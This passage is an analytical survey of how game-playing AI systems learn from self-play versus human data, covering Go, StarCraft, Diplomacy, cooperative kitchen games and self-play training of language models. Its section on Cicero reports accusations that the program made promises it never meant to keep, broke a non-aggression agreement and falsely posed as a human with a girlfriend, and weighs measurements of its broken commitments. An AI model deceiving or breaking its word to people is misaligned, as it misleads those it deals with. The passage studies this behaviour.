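where the sum runs over all moves a, and the last term discourages large weights θ. The middle term has the same form as a language model's pretraining loss. The network is still learning to predict moves, but they come from its own search instead of from a person, and the search gets better as the network does. Suppose the network gives a good move a probability of 10 per cent, and the search finds that it leads to a win and raises this to 60. After training, the network suggests the move more readily, so the next search can spend its time looking further ahead.

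In self-play, AlphaGo Zero's opponent improved at the same rate as it did, because both were the same program. A new version replaced the best one so far only if it won more than 55 per cent of 400 games against it. After three hours of training, the program was greedily capturing stones, like a human beginner. After three days, it had played 4.9 million games and learned most of the concepts that people use. Human players learn early about ladders, which are long sequences of captures, but the program learned them much later than the researchers expected.

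### Predicting professionals and beating them

Silver and colleagues compared self-play with imitation directly by training an identical network on human games. They then tested how often each network's top-ranked move matched the move a professional had played.

| Network | Professional moves predicted |
|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% |
| Self-play for 3 days | 49.0% |
| Larger network, self-play for 40 days | 51.3% |

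The human-trained network was the best at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-play program beat it within a day of starting to learn. A learner can therefore be worse at predicting experts' moves but better at winning. (Silver and colleagues write that the human-trained network also predicted the results of professional games better, but its error in their table is larger, 0.207 against 0.177.) The human-trained network learned from amateur games, so the comparison does not show how well a network trained only on professional games would play.

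The self-play networks were trained without any professional games, yet they predicted about half of professionals' moves. Strong moves in Go seem to be much the same whether a human or a program finds them, so a program can work out a good deal of human Go knowledge by playing itself. It could not work out human conventions this way, such as which side of the road people drive on.

The researchers also rated several versions of the program on a scale where a 200-point lead means the stronger player should win about three games in four.

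| Program | Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui | Began with human moves | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | Began with human moves | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Began with human moves | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | None | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network, without search | None | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0 after three days of training. It also had a better network design, so the win is weaker evidence against using human data than it would otherwise be. In a separate experiment, two design changes added about 600 Elo points each, which would account for most of the 1,446-point gap in the table.

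AlphaGo Master is a better comparison because it used the same network design, learning method and search as AlphaGo Zero. The 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero beat it by 89 games to 11. But Master also used some hand-designed board features, so its human games may not explain the loss. DeepMind (2017) attributed AlphaGo Zero's strength to being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". But Master started from human games and still beat top professionals 60–0, so human data did not limit it to human level once it trained by self-play.

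Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength also came from search. Without it, the network was rated 2,130 points lower, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. Search can improve the network's moves only because the program can compute exactly what position each move will produce.

### Imitation and competition in StarCraft

StarCraft II players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings, all in real time. They see an opponent's forces only when their own are nearby. Each player commands one of three races with different units. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how DeepMind's program AlphaStar was trained first by imitation and then by competition.

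In the imitation stage, Vinyals and colleagues trained a program on 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 per cent, and then on 16,000 wins by much stronger players. The program averaged a rating of 3,699 against people on the game's official server, above 84 per cent of ranked players. A program that had only imitated recorded games could thus beat most ranked players in live play, which is similar to the claim that language models can inherit social intelligence from text without competitive training.

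However, everyone in the recorded games was rated above 3,500, and the winners in the smaller set above 6,200, so the StarCraft program was only slightly better than the weakest players it imitated. The chess networks that outplayed the people they imitated did much better by this standard. The StarCraft program may have done worse partly because Vinyals and colleagues wanted this stage to produce a varied player more than a strong one. Small mistakes may also have led it into positions that the human players rarely reached.

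In the competitive stage, the reward depended mainly on who won. Ordinary self-play in StarCraft can cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. An agent that plays only against its latest version can forget how to beat an older one. The researchers therefore built a league in which agents also played against frozen copies of earlier agents.

| Type of agent | Whom it played | Purpose |
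|---|---|---|
| 3 main agents | Themselves and past players of every type | To beat everyone |
| 3 main exploiters | The main agents, current or past | To find weaknesses in the main agents |
| 6 league exploiters | All past players | To find strategies that nobody in the league could beat |

The league chose a main agent's opponents from among past players, favouring those the agent was least likely to beat. If the agent beat an opponent with probability x, that opponent's chance of selection was proportional to (1 − x)ᵏ, where a larger k favours hard opponents more strongly. With k = 2, for example, an opponent that the agent beat half the time would be chosen 25 times as often as one that it beat nine times in ten.

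After 44 days, the league contained almost 900 players. The main agents reached ratings of 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835 with the three races, which placed them in the game's highest division and above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players. Competition therefore raised AlphaStar from above average to the level of the best players. But AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts, so opponents had little chance to study its habits. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test did not directly measure how easily people could exploit it in repeated play.

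### What happened without human data

The researchers then measured how much AlphaStar depended on human games, using a smaller version of the experiment with one map, one race and less training. The ratings from this smaller version are on a different scale from those on the official server.

| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| Self-play with no human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Competition, starting from the imitation network | 1,020 |
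| The same, with a penalty for departing from the imitation network | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following strategies from human games | 1,540 |
| The game's "very easy" computer opponent | 418 |
| The game's "elite" computer opponent | 603 |

Imitation gave AlphaStar a good start, but most of the later improvement came from continuing to use human data during competitive training. Competitive training added 84 points when it only started from the imitation network, and 464 when it also penalized the agent for diverging from that network's choices, as measured by KL divergence. Without the penalty, an agent can soon drop most of the human strategies for whatever beats its current opponents. Developers use a similar penalty when they train language models on human preferences.

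Sutton's warning against relying on human knowledge applies better to Go than to StarCraft, partly because StarCraft has so many possible actions. At each step, AlphaStar chooses what to do, which units should do it, where, and when to act next, which gives about 10²⁶ possible choices. Most of these are useless, and a good plan may need thousands of suitable choices in order. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, it will at first use them badly and lose, so training discourages aircraft before the agent learns how to use them.

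Human examples can make an agent far more likely to complete a long strategy. Suppose a strategy works only if the player makes 20 particular choices. An agent that makes each choice 10 per cent of the time will complete the strategy in one game out of 10²⁰. An agent that has learned from people to make each one half the time will complete it in about one game out of a million. Vinyals and colleagues ran 16,000 games at once for each learning agent, so if games lasted ten minutes, the second agent would complete the strategy about every ten hours, while the first would practically never complete it.

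AlphaGo Zero also had far more to learn from in each game than AlphaStar did. Even random players finish a game of Go with a winner, and at every move the search gave the network better move probabilities to copy. AlphaStar did not use search, which is difficult without an accurate model of what will happen next, so it had to learn largely from one win or loss after thousands of actions.

Human data may not be necessary in StarCraft. The researchers limited training in these experiments, and a program trained without human games might play much better with more computing power. Still, imitation greatly reduced the exploration AlphaStar needed.

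### Superhuman players with simple weaknesses

In theory, ideal forms of self-play in two-player zero-sum games lead to a Nash equilibrium, which would leave an opponent no weakness to exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for such weaknesses in KataGo, which was then the strongest publicly available Go program and had learned by self-play in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero.

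The researchers trained an attacking program solely to beat a fixed version of KataGo. When the attacker searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, which gave it an unusually good model of its opponent. The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early. It then passed as well, ending the game while it was ahead under the scoring rules KataGo had trained on. Training this attacker took only 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

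Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained a new attacker. The new attacker lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then captured them all. The table shows the results against KataGo with and without the rule.

| Attack | Version of KataGo | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Early pass | Original, no search | 99.9% |
| Capturing the ring | With the passing rule, no search | 100% |
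| Capturing the ring | With the passing rule, 4,096 search steps per move | 95.7% |
| Capturing the ring | Original, 10 million search steps per move | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 search steps. Yet human amateurs could beat the attackers. Experts also learned to capture the ring and used the technique to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

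A version of KataGo trained to resist the attack still had the underlying weakness, so adding a rule or training against a known attack did not protect KataGo from other attacks. Self-play probably did not expose this weakness because strong programs rarely play like the attackers, which left KataGo with little practice against such odd moves. Like imitation, self-play can leave a program unprepared for unfamiliar situations.

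KataGo also could not learn from its defeats, because the researchers kept its weights fixed. A person who kept losing to the same trick would probably try a different reply. A negotiating program with fixed weights could have a similar problem if its users found an argument that always worked and shared it with each other.

### Less variety among strong players

Wojciech Czarnecki, who also worked on AlphaStar, and colleagues argued in 2020 that in games like Go, average players often form cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. They argued that cycles are rarer at the top, where the stronger player usually wins. This is plausible because there are many ways to play moderately well but far fewer ways to play almost perfectly.

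Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues attribute the limits of competition to this loss of variety. Strong players with only a few strategies left soon stop giving each other new problems, so the autocurriculum ends.

AlphaStar's league offers some support. Vinyals and colleagues counted around 3,000,000 rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among the main agents. Part of the difference is that there were more exploiters than main agents. The main agents were also trained to beat everyone, whereas an exploiter could succeed with a strategy that lost to other players.

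Wang and colleagues dispute that strong players can be ranked so neatly. Their attackers beat KataGo, which beats professionals, yet amateurs beat the attackers. This cycle includes a superhuman player, but the attackers were not skilled at Go in general. Strong players may still form few such cycles among themselves, as Czarnecki and colleagues argue, while remaining vulnerable to a weak opponent that exploits a particular flaw. Similarly, someone who can outwit experienced negotiators might be at a loss with a person who ignores the usual tactics.

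### What carries over to dealing with people

Social life resembles StarCraft more than Go in several ways. People conceal their plans, the effects of what they say may appear only much later, and the number of possible actions is enormous. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ different sequences of 20 words, nearly all of them nonsense. A program that began with random words would be very unlikely to produce a persuasive offer, so human text should be at least as valuable a starting point as human games were for AlphaStar.

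Competitive training is also easier in both games than it would be in social life, because exact rules determine what each move does and a program can practise in a perfect copy of the game. Developers who wanted to simulate a customer's response to an apology would have no such rules to work from. They could have another language model play the customer, but a program might then learn to exploit that model's quirks, just as the attackers exploited KataGo's.

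A game with a clear winner is also easy to score. In a negotiation, a developer can reward a good price, but this ignores whether the other side felt cheated and will refuse to deal again. A program trained only to get a good price, as AlphaGo Zero was trained only to win, could get better prices while becoming worse at the social skill the developer wanted.

Finally, a computer can repeat a game much faster than a person can. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games of Go in three days, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years. Conversations with real people take time and can do harm, so a developer who wants millions of them will have to use copies of a program for most of the practice. In Go, the skill gained by playing copies also worked against human professionals, but in a conversation two copies could develop a way of bargaining that suits them both and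 would baffle a human partner.

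## Human data and self-play in games with partners and allies

Copies of a program trained through self-play may develop habits that baffle a human partner. This risk hardly matters in Go, where the players have nothing to cooperate on, but it matters a great deal in games with partners or allies, which are also closer to ordinary social life.

### When self-play is safe

An equilibrium strategy is safe in a two-player zero-sum game because the opponent can do no better than play an equilibrium strategy too, and the first player gains anything the opponent loses by playing differently. A program that finds an equilibrium by self-play will therefore at least break even on average in a balanced game. It doesn't matter which equilibrium the program finds, because all the equilibria of such a game have the same value and players can swap a strategy from one for a strategy from another, as Drabent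 explains in slides on game-playing programs.

Neither fact holds once players can gain or lose together. Suppose two people want to meet in a town with four cafés and can't contact each other. Meeting at any of the cafés is an equilibrium, because neither person gains by going somewhere else alone. Two copies of a program that trained together will meet every time, but if training picked their café at random, there is only a one in four chance that it's the one people use. With ten independent choices between two options, the chance of matching human custom on all ten is about one in a thousand. More practice won't help, because the copies already score perfectly and nothing in their games reveals what people do. Game theorists use the term "equilibrium selection" for the question of which equilibrium players end up in.

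Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, argue that even infinite computing power would not remove this problem. For example, a program that learned to communicate purely by self-play would almost certainly not end up speaking English. They accept that self-play has also worked in six-player poker, but poker is highly adversarial. Noam Brown, who worked on the Diplomacy study, said in an October 2025 lecture that people's intuitions about self-play are overfitted to games like Go and chess, according to the notes in *Lecture 06* (2025).

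This complicates the case for competition. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues think that learners can keep setting each other new problems only outside two-player zero-sum games. If so, learners can learn the most from interaction in the games where self-play is least sure to produce skills that work with people.

### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide £100 and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects, both get nothing. Any division can be an equilibrium. For example, if the responder refuses everything below £30, the proposer does best to offer exactly £30, and the responder does best to accept it. The same reasoning works for £1 or £70.

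Game theorists usually exclude equilibria that depend on a threat a player would not want to carry out. A responder who refuses £5 loses £5, so the threat to refuse is not credible. If the players divide a dollar in whole cents, two equilibria remain, according to the encyclopedia entry *Ultimatum game*. The proposer offers nothing in one and one cent in the other, and the responder accepts in both. A program rewarded for the money it wins in single rounds would tend to learn something similar, since accepting any positive offer pays more than refusing it.

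People often reject low offers because they find them unfair. Suppose a proposer offers a responder a share of £100, and both get nothing if the responder rejects it. People accept an offer of £1 one time in ten and an offer of £40 nineteen times in twenty. A program that practised against copies of itself that accept any offer of £1 or more will offer £1, because that was the best reply to every responder it met in training. This earns £99 from a copy but an average of only £9.90 from a person, while offering a person £40 would earn an average of £57. Records of human play would have shown which offers people accept, so imitation can supply information that self-play lacks.

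### Diplomacy from scratch

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players command the armies and fleets of European powers on the eve of the First World War. A player wins by controlling 18 of the map's 34 supply centres. All units are equally strong, but one unit can support another's attack, even if they belong to different players. Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* that nobody can win without help, so players have to form alliances. Two neighbours can both gain at the expense of a third, although the game is zero-sum overall.

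In the standard game, players negotiate in private before each turn, then reveal their orders simultaneously. Their promises aren't binding. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they have to show their intentions through their moves. The studies of no-press play below score unfinished games by squaring each player's number of centres and dividing by the sum of everyone's squares. If the four surviving players have 10, 10, 8 and 6 centres, each player with 10 scores 100/300, or 33 per cent. Seven equally good players would each average one seventh, or 14.3 per cent.

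The first successful neural networks for Diplomacy relied on imitating human players. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained one on more than 150,000 human games, and it beat popular rule-based programs. They trained it further by self-play, which, according to Bakhtin and colleagues, made it stronger among other self-play programs but weaker among programs that imitate people.

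Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, then trained a program called DORA without human games, starting from random networks. On each turn, one network generates promising sets of orders for every player, and DORA computes an approximate equilibrium among them. Training then adjusts this network's output, and a second network's estimate of who is winning, to match the result. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible sets of orders, so DORA searches for new ones by changing the orders of neighbouring units in sets that already seem good.

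In a two-player version, France against Austria, DORA scored 87 per cent over 26 games against leading human players, or 78 per cent after a statistical correction that reduces the effect of luck. Much like KataGo, it was still exploitable, and a program trained only to beat it won at least 85 per cent of the time. The results were different in the full game, where Bakhtin and colleagues put one copy of a program at a table with six copies of another. The programs they tested included SearchBot, an earlier one that had learned from human games and looked one turn ahead.

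| One copy of | Six copies of | Score of the single copy |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first training run | DORA, second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second training run | DORA, first training run | 3.2% |
| Self-play from a human starting point | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Self-play from a human starting point | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA's 11 per cent could mean that it was a fairly weak player, but then SearchBot should have done better among six DORAs. The matches between the two training runs are better evidence. Both runs used the same method and neither had seen a human game, so a difference in skill doesn't easily explain why each did badly among copies of the other. Most likely, each run developed its own conventions. For example, when two allies attack a province, one unit must move in while the other supports it. Either unit can take either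 role, but the attack fails if both move or both give support.

The program that started from human data did well among human-like players and badly among copies of DORA. In its best version, a network trained on human data suggested the orders throughout self-play without being updated.

### Rewarding good moves and penalising strange ones

A program could follow human conventions by imitating people outright, but imitators tend to be weaker than the people they copy in games that need planning. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, proposed a method called piKL that looks for moves with a high payoff but subtracts a penalty for departing from human play. As in training on human preferences, the penalty is a KL divergence, here from a model that imitates people, multiplied by a number λ. The chance of taking action a is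 then

p(a) ∝ h(a) exp(u(a)/λ)

where h(a) is the probability the imitation model gives to the action and u(a) is its expected payoff.

Suppose people choose the first of two actions 80 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent, but the first has a payoff of 1 and the second a payoff of 2. With λ = 1, the weights are 0.8 × e¹ ≈ 2.17 and 0.2 × e² ≈ 1.48. Dividing each by their total gives probabilities of about 0.60 and 0.40.

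| λ | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | Under 0.001 | Over 0.999 |

The larger λ is, the more closely the program imitates people and the less it pursues the payoff. An action that people never take has h(a) = 0 and therefore zero probability at every λ, so the program only chooses actions that a person might take.

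In a game, the payoff u(a) depends on what the other players do, and piKL predicts their actions with the same rule. It starts with an initial prediction of everyone's choices, calculates the payoffs, applies the rule to each player and averages the result with its earlier predictions. It repeats these steps until the predictions settle.

Jacob and colleagues found that looking ahead in this way can also make a program more human-like. Adding search to an imitation network raised its accuracy at predicting human moves from 53.2 to 54.3 per cent for chess players rated about 1900, and from 57.8 to 58.5 per cent for Go professionals. With some settings, the network with search predicted human moves better than the network alone and beat it in over 90 per cent of games. People plan ahead, and a network that only imitates their moves seems to miss some of that planning. In no-press Diplomacy,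 piKL predicted human moves as accurately as imitation did and played much better.

### Diplodocus against human players

Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) used piKL within self-play to train a program called Diplodocus. To allow for differences in how closely players follow human habits, Diplodocus predicts their moves using a range of λ values. It chooses its own moves with a very low λ, so it can anticipate human play without copying human mistakes.

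The researchers tested it in a tournament of 200 no-press games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one of four programs, and each program played 50 games. The people knew that a program was playing but not which player it was, and they earned an hourly fee whatever their results, which gave them less reason to collude.

| Program | Training | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
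|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play, held close to human play | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a looser hold | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Learned to beat human-imitation models | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play with no human data | 13% | 32 |

The tournament shows a large gap between the programs that used human data and DORA, which scored slightly below average against human players despite having beaten leading players in the two-player game. The margins of error, three or four percentage points, were too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or clearly better than BRBot. Three experts also reviewed the games without knowing which program was which. All three chose a version of Diplodocus both as the strongest program and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

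In a separate comparison, DORA scored 13 per cent against a mixed population of other programs. A version that started from human imitation and then trained by ordinary self-play scored 15 per cent, and the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28 and 29 per cent. This suggests that the human starting point alone added very little and that, as with AlphaStar, most of the benefit came from staying close to human play during competitive training. A program that only imitated people scored 6 per cent, although it was an older design and might have done better with a newer network.

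### How Cicero connected talk to plans

No-press Diplomacy leaves out negotiation, the most obviously social part of the game. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) restored it with Cicero, a program that combined piKL with a language model. The language model was small by current standards, with 2.7 billion parameters. After pretraining on internet text, it learned to imitate nearly 13 million messages from about 40,000 human games.

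A language model that only imitated those messages would talk like a typical player, whether or not the talk served its plans. The researchers therefore labelled each message in the training data with the moves that it implied for the sender and the recipient. The model learned to write messages to fit a given set of moves, called an intent. During a game, Cicero works as follows:

1. An imitation model predicts what each player will do, given the board and the conversation so far.
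2. piKL revises these predictions according to what would benefit each player. If England promises to withdraw but would gain by attacking, for example, Cicero may still expect an attack.
3. Cicero chooses the best move for itself against those predictions, with a small penalty for departing from what a person would do after such a conversation.
4. The language model writes a message to fit that move and a move that Cicero wants from the recipient.
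5. Filters discard messages that are nonsensical, contradict the intent or would give away too much.
6. Whenever Cicero sends or receives a message, it plans again.

Cicero also learned by self-play, but those games contained no conversations, because simulating dialogue would have taken a great deal of computation. It therefore learned to talk by imitation, while self-play improved its judgement of moves and positions. In a test on 126 situations, experts rated 21 per cent of messages as high quality when the model was given neither the board nor an intent, and 37 per cent when it was given both.

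Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes for negotiation each turn. Its average score was 25.8 per cent, against 12.4 per cent for its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top tenth of participants who played more than one game. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league. The opponents did not know they were playing a program, and none of their messages during the games suggested that they had noticed.

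### Strategy, persuasion and honesty

These scores do not show whether Cicero won by talking well or by moving well. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) first had seven copies of Cicero play each other in 180 games. In each game three copies could send messages and four could not. In some games these three could write freely, in others they could discuss only moves, and in the rest they sent random messages from old games. The most useful kind of talk gained a copy only 0.2 supply centres over random messages, an effect that could easily be zero, whereas playing France instead of Russia gained it 2.8.

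Copies of one program may have little need to talk because they already plan alike, so the researchers also ran 24 games in which two to four people played and Cicero took the remaining seats. Everyone knew that some opponents were programs. Cicero won 20 of the games. It filled 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if all the players had been equally good. The average number of supply centres is better evidence of its strength, and Cicero finished with more than the people did for each of the seven powers.

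The people recorded their planned moves before each round of negotiation. Wongkamjan and colleagues counted an attempt at persuasion as successful if the recipient replaced a planned move with the one the sender suggested. People persuaded each other in 21.1 per cent of attempts, and Cicero persuaded people in 10.9 per cent. Some of this gap may reflect distrust of programs rather than poor messages, because people could usually tell by the end of a game which opponents were Cicero. Even so, Cicero did not need exceptional persuasion to win. Diplodocus had scored about as well against people without sending any messages, although its opponents were different. The finding is weak evidence about current models, which have a far better record in persuasion experiments.

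Cicero's honesty is more disputed. Bakhtin and colleagues describe its dialogue as "largely honest and helpful", but *AI Deception* (2023) accuses it of premeditated deception, broken agreements and outright lies. In one of the survey's examples, Cicero, playing France, made a commitment it never intended to keep. In another, playing Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. The survey also describes a lie in which Cicero posed as a human player with a girlfriend.

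Wongkamjan and colleagues measured how often each side broke its word, and compared this with how often people suspected a lie.

| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Messages the recipient thought were lies |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 0.76% | 14.4% |
| A person to Cicero | 1.2% | Not measured |
| A person to another person | 1.5% | 7.1% |

On this measure Cicero kept its word more often than people did, yet people suspected it twice as often. They were poor judges of lying in general and correctly identified only five of one another's lies. But the measure is rough, since about half of the broken commitments the software flagged were false alarms. Because it only compared messages with specific moves, it also could not detect false promises of alliance. Cicero's low rate of broken commitments therefore doesn't refute the examples in *AI Deception*.

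Cicero's design helps explain how both accounts can be partly right. Each message fits the move Cicero is planning when it writes, so many of its statements are accurate. But it plans again after every message, and no rule requires it to keep an earlier promise. It also doesn't account for how a betrayal will affect its relationship with another player later in the game. The message about a girlfriend probably comes from the training data instead. The language model learned from messages by human players, who sometimes mention their private lives, and such details are false when a program repeats them.

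### Partners trained without human data

Human data seems essential in Diplomacy, but experiments with Overcooked, a simpler cooperative game, are less clear. Two players control cooks in a small kitchen and serve as many orders of soup as they can before time runs out. For each order, they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish and serve it. Both get the same score, so they have no reason to compete, but they can easily get in each other's way.

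Carroll and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, trained some programs by self-play and others with a model that imitated people. The self-play programs did very well with copies of themselves but much worse with a second imitation model, built from separate human data. The drop was smaller with real people. Carroll and colleagues argued that programs meant to work with people should learn from human data.

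Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, got better results from self-play alone by varying the practice partners. They trained many self-play programs from different random starting points, kept earlier, less skilled versions of each, and then trained a new program to cooperate with all of them. The different starting points produce partners with different conventions, and the earlier versions make mistakes, so the new program can't rely on a single routine. With new human partners, it scored significantly higher than ordinary self-play programs and than a program trained with a human-imitation model. People also preferred to work with it.

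Varied self-play can therefore teach a program to cooperate with strangers, at least in a small kitchen. However, the training partners vary only in ways that the reward encourages. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen in which tomato soup takes extra steps, so every program in the training collection cooks onion soup. A human partner who dislikes onions may start a tomato soup anyway, and a program trained by the method of Strouse and colleagues then spoils it. Adding more efficient cooks to the collection would not prevent this, because none of them would choose the less efficient dish.

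*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) introduced CoMeDi, a method that searches for variety more deliberately. It trains programs to cooperate well with copies of themselves but badly with the programs found before them, so each new program has to discover a different convention. In a study with 25 people, CoMeDi was the only program with which people scored higher on average than with an expert human partner, though the difference was barely significant. The people followed several conventions, and the one that ordinary self-play had found suited only half of the situations where the conventions differed.

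Later work combines the two sources of partners or relies on quick adaptation. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trains a model on simulated players to generate many kinds of partner, then adjusts the model with a small amount of human data. *CooT* (2025) uses a network that adapts to its partner from the record of their play, without further training. In its human study, each participant played once with each of seven programs in every kitchen, so a program had only one game per kitchen to learn a person's habits.

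Hanabi is a harder test of conventions because its players can communicate only through a few restricted hints. Players cooperate, and each can see everyone's cards except their own. A hint may name only a colour or a number, so experienced players give hints extra meanings, such as "play this card now". A program with different conventions will misread them, and Bakhtin and colleagues cite two studies in which ordinary self-play programs did poorly with people or human-like partners. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) applies piKL to this problem. It simulates people of different skill by varying λ, then trains a program to play well with them. The human-imitation model in the penalty stays fixed throughout so that the program's hints keep the meanings people give them.

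The choice between human data and varied self-play probably depends on how many conventions a game allows. In a small kitchen game, a varied set of self-play programs can cover many of the workable routines, including those people use. Larger games allow more conventions, and negotiation in words allows far more still. Bakhtin and colleagues noted in 2022 that methods without human data were not yet competitive with people in large cooperative games.

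## Training language models by self-play

A language model already knows many human conventions before it plays its first game, so self-play starts from a much better position than it did in StarCraft or Diplomacy. If the model improves after playing copies of itself, it may have learned from facing an opponent that kept improving. But reinforcement learning on problems with no opponent might have helped just as much, or training may mostly have taught the model to use abilities it already had from pretraining. These explanations can all be partly true, but only a benefit from the opponent would support the idea that machines need to train against rivals.

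A method's name does not always show whether it involves competition. In "self-play fine-tuning", a model learns to make its replies harder to tell apart from a set of example replies. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) argues that this is a form of imitation learning.

### How SPIRAL works

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained language models on three text games. One was tic-tac-toe. Another was Kuhn poker, which has only three cards, and each player gets one and may bet a chip on it. In the third, the players traded resources that each of them valued differently. Even the trading game ended in a win for one player and a loss for the other, or a draw. Training repeats these steps:

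1. The same model plays both sides of a game, and the prompt tells it which role it has. At each turn it writes out its reasoning and then its move.
2. When the game ends, each role receives a result R, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. There is no reward before the end.
3. The program keeps a separate baseline b for each role in each game, which estimates how well that role usually does. It updates the baseline by the rule b ← αb + (1 − α)R, with α = 0.95.
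4. It computes the advantage, R − b. If this is positive, training makes everything the role wrote during the game more likely, and if it is negative, less likely.
5. The updated model plays the next games, so both sides have changed.

Suppose the player who moves first in tic-tac-toe has a baseline of 0.2, because moving first helps. After a win, the baseline becomes 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.24, and the advantage is 0.76. After a loss instead, the baseline becomes 0.14 and the advantage is −1.14, so training reacts more strongly to the less expected result. A single baseline for both roles could not correct for the benefit of moving first, because the two players' results in a zero-sum game always average zero, however much one role is favoured.

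When Liu and colleagues removed the separate baselines, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing within 100 to 200 training steps, and its score on mathematics tests fell from 35 to 12 per cent. They attribute this to noisy updates.

### What the models gained

Liu and colleagues then gave the models eight tests unrelated to games, six in mathematics and two in science and general knowledge. For comparison, they trained the same models to imitate 25,000 winning games that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, had played against itself.

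| Model | Before training | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

Self-play worked better than imitating a stronger player's games for every model, but the gains were large only for base models. The DeepSeek model, which had already learned to reason at length, gained 1.4 points. This suggests that self-play mostly gave the base models something that ordinary reasoning training also provides.

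The games are also too simple to teach much about people. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 43.4 per cent after training on Kuhn poker alone, almost as high as after training on all three games. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 look for habits of reasoning in the transcripts. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72 per cent of games and 71 per cent of mathematics solutions. It calculated expected values in 78 per cent of games but only 28 per cent of solutions. These habits may well explain the higher test scores. But mathematics textbooks use both often, so the model could have learned them in pretraining and learned from the games to use them more.

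The model's results in games are more relevant to social skill. The table shows how often each model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. Training included only the first three games.

| Game | Base model | Instruction-tuned model, no game training | After self-play on three games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 17.5% | 52.7% | 54.3% |
| Kuhn poker | 21.5% | 48.5% | 53.9% |
| Negotiation | 15.6% | 46.2% | 33.2% |
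| Snake | 7.8% | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| Pig Dice | 0.2% | 97.6% | 99.8% |
| Truth and Deception | 49.6% | 75.5% | 84.0% |
| Average | 18.7% | 57.6% | 59.5% |

Self-play seems to have produced a large gain over the base model, but a gain of only two points on average over a model that had been through ordinary post-training. The self-play model was clearly worse than that model at negotiation, the most social of the three games used in self-play. Even a version trained only on negotiation won just 39.1 per cent of its negotiation games.

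The base model's scores also understate what it knew. A player choosing random moves beat Gemini more often than the base model did at both tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker. The base model probably lost many games because it failed to give a legal move in the required format, so some of its later improvement may not have been strategic. Understated baseline scores are a common problem in research on reasoning. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found that several papers reported scores for models before reinforcement learning that were lower than those models' official results. They argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat what the original model can do when its prompt contains a few worked examples.

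### How much the opponent matters

To test whether the improving opponent was responsible for the gains on the reasoning tests, Liu and colleagues trained models against fixed opponents. Training against random moves made the model collapse. Training against a fixed language model helped at first, but the gains were smaller than with self-play and levelled off.

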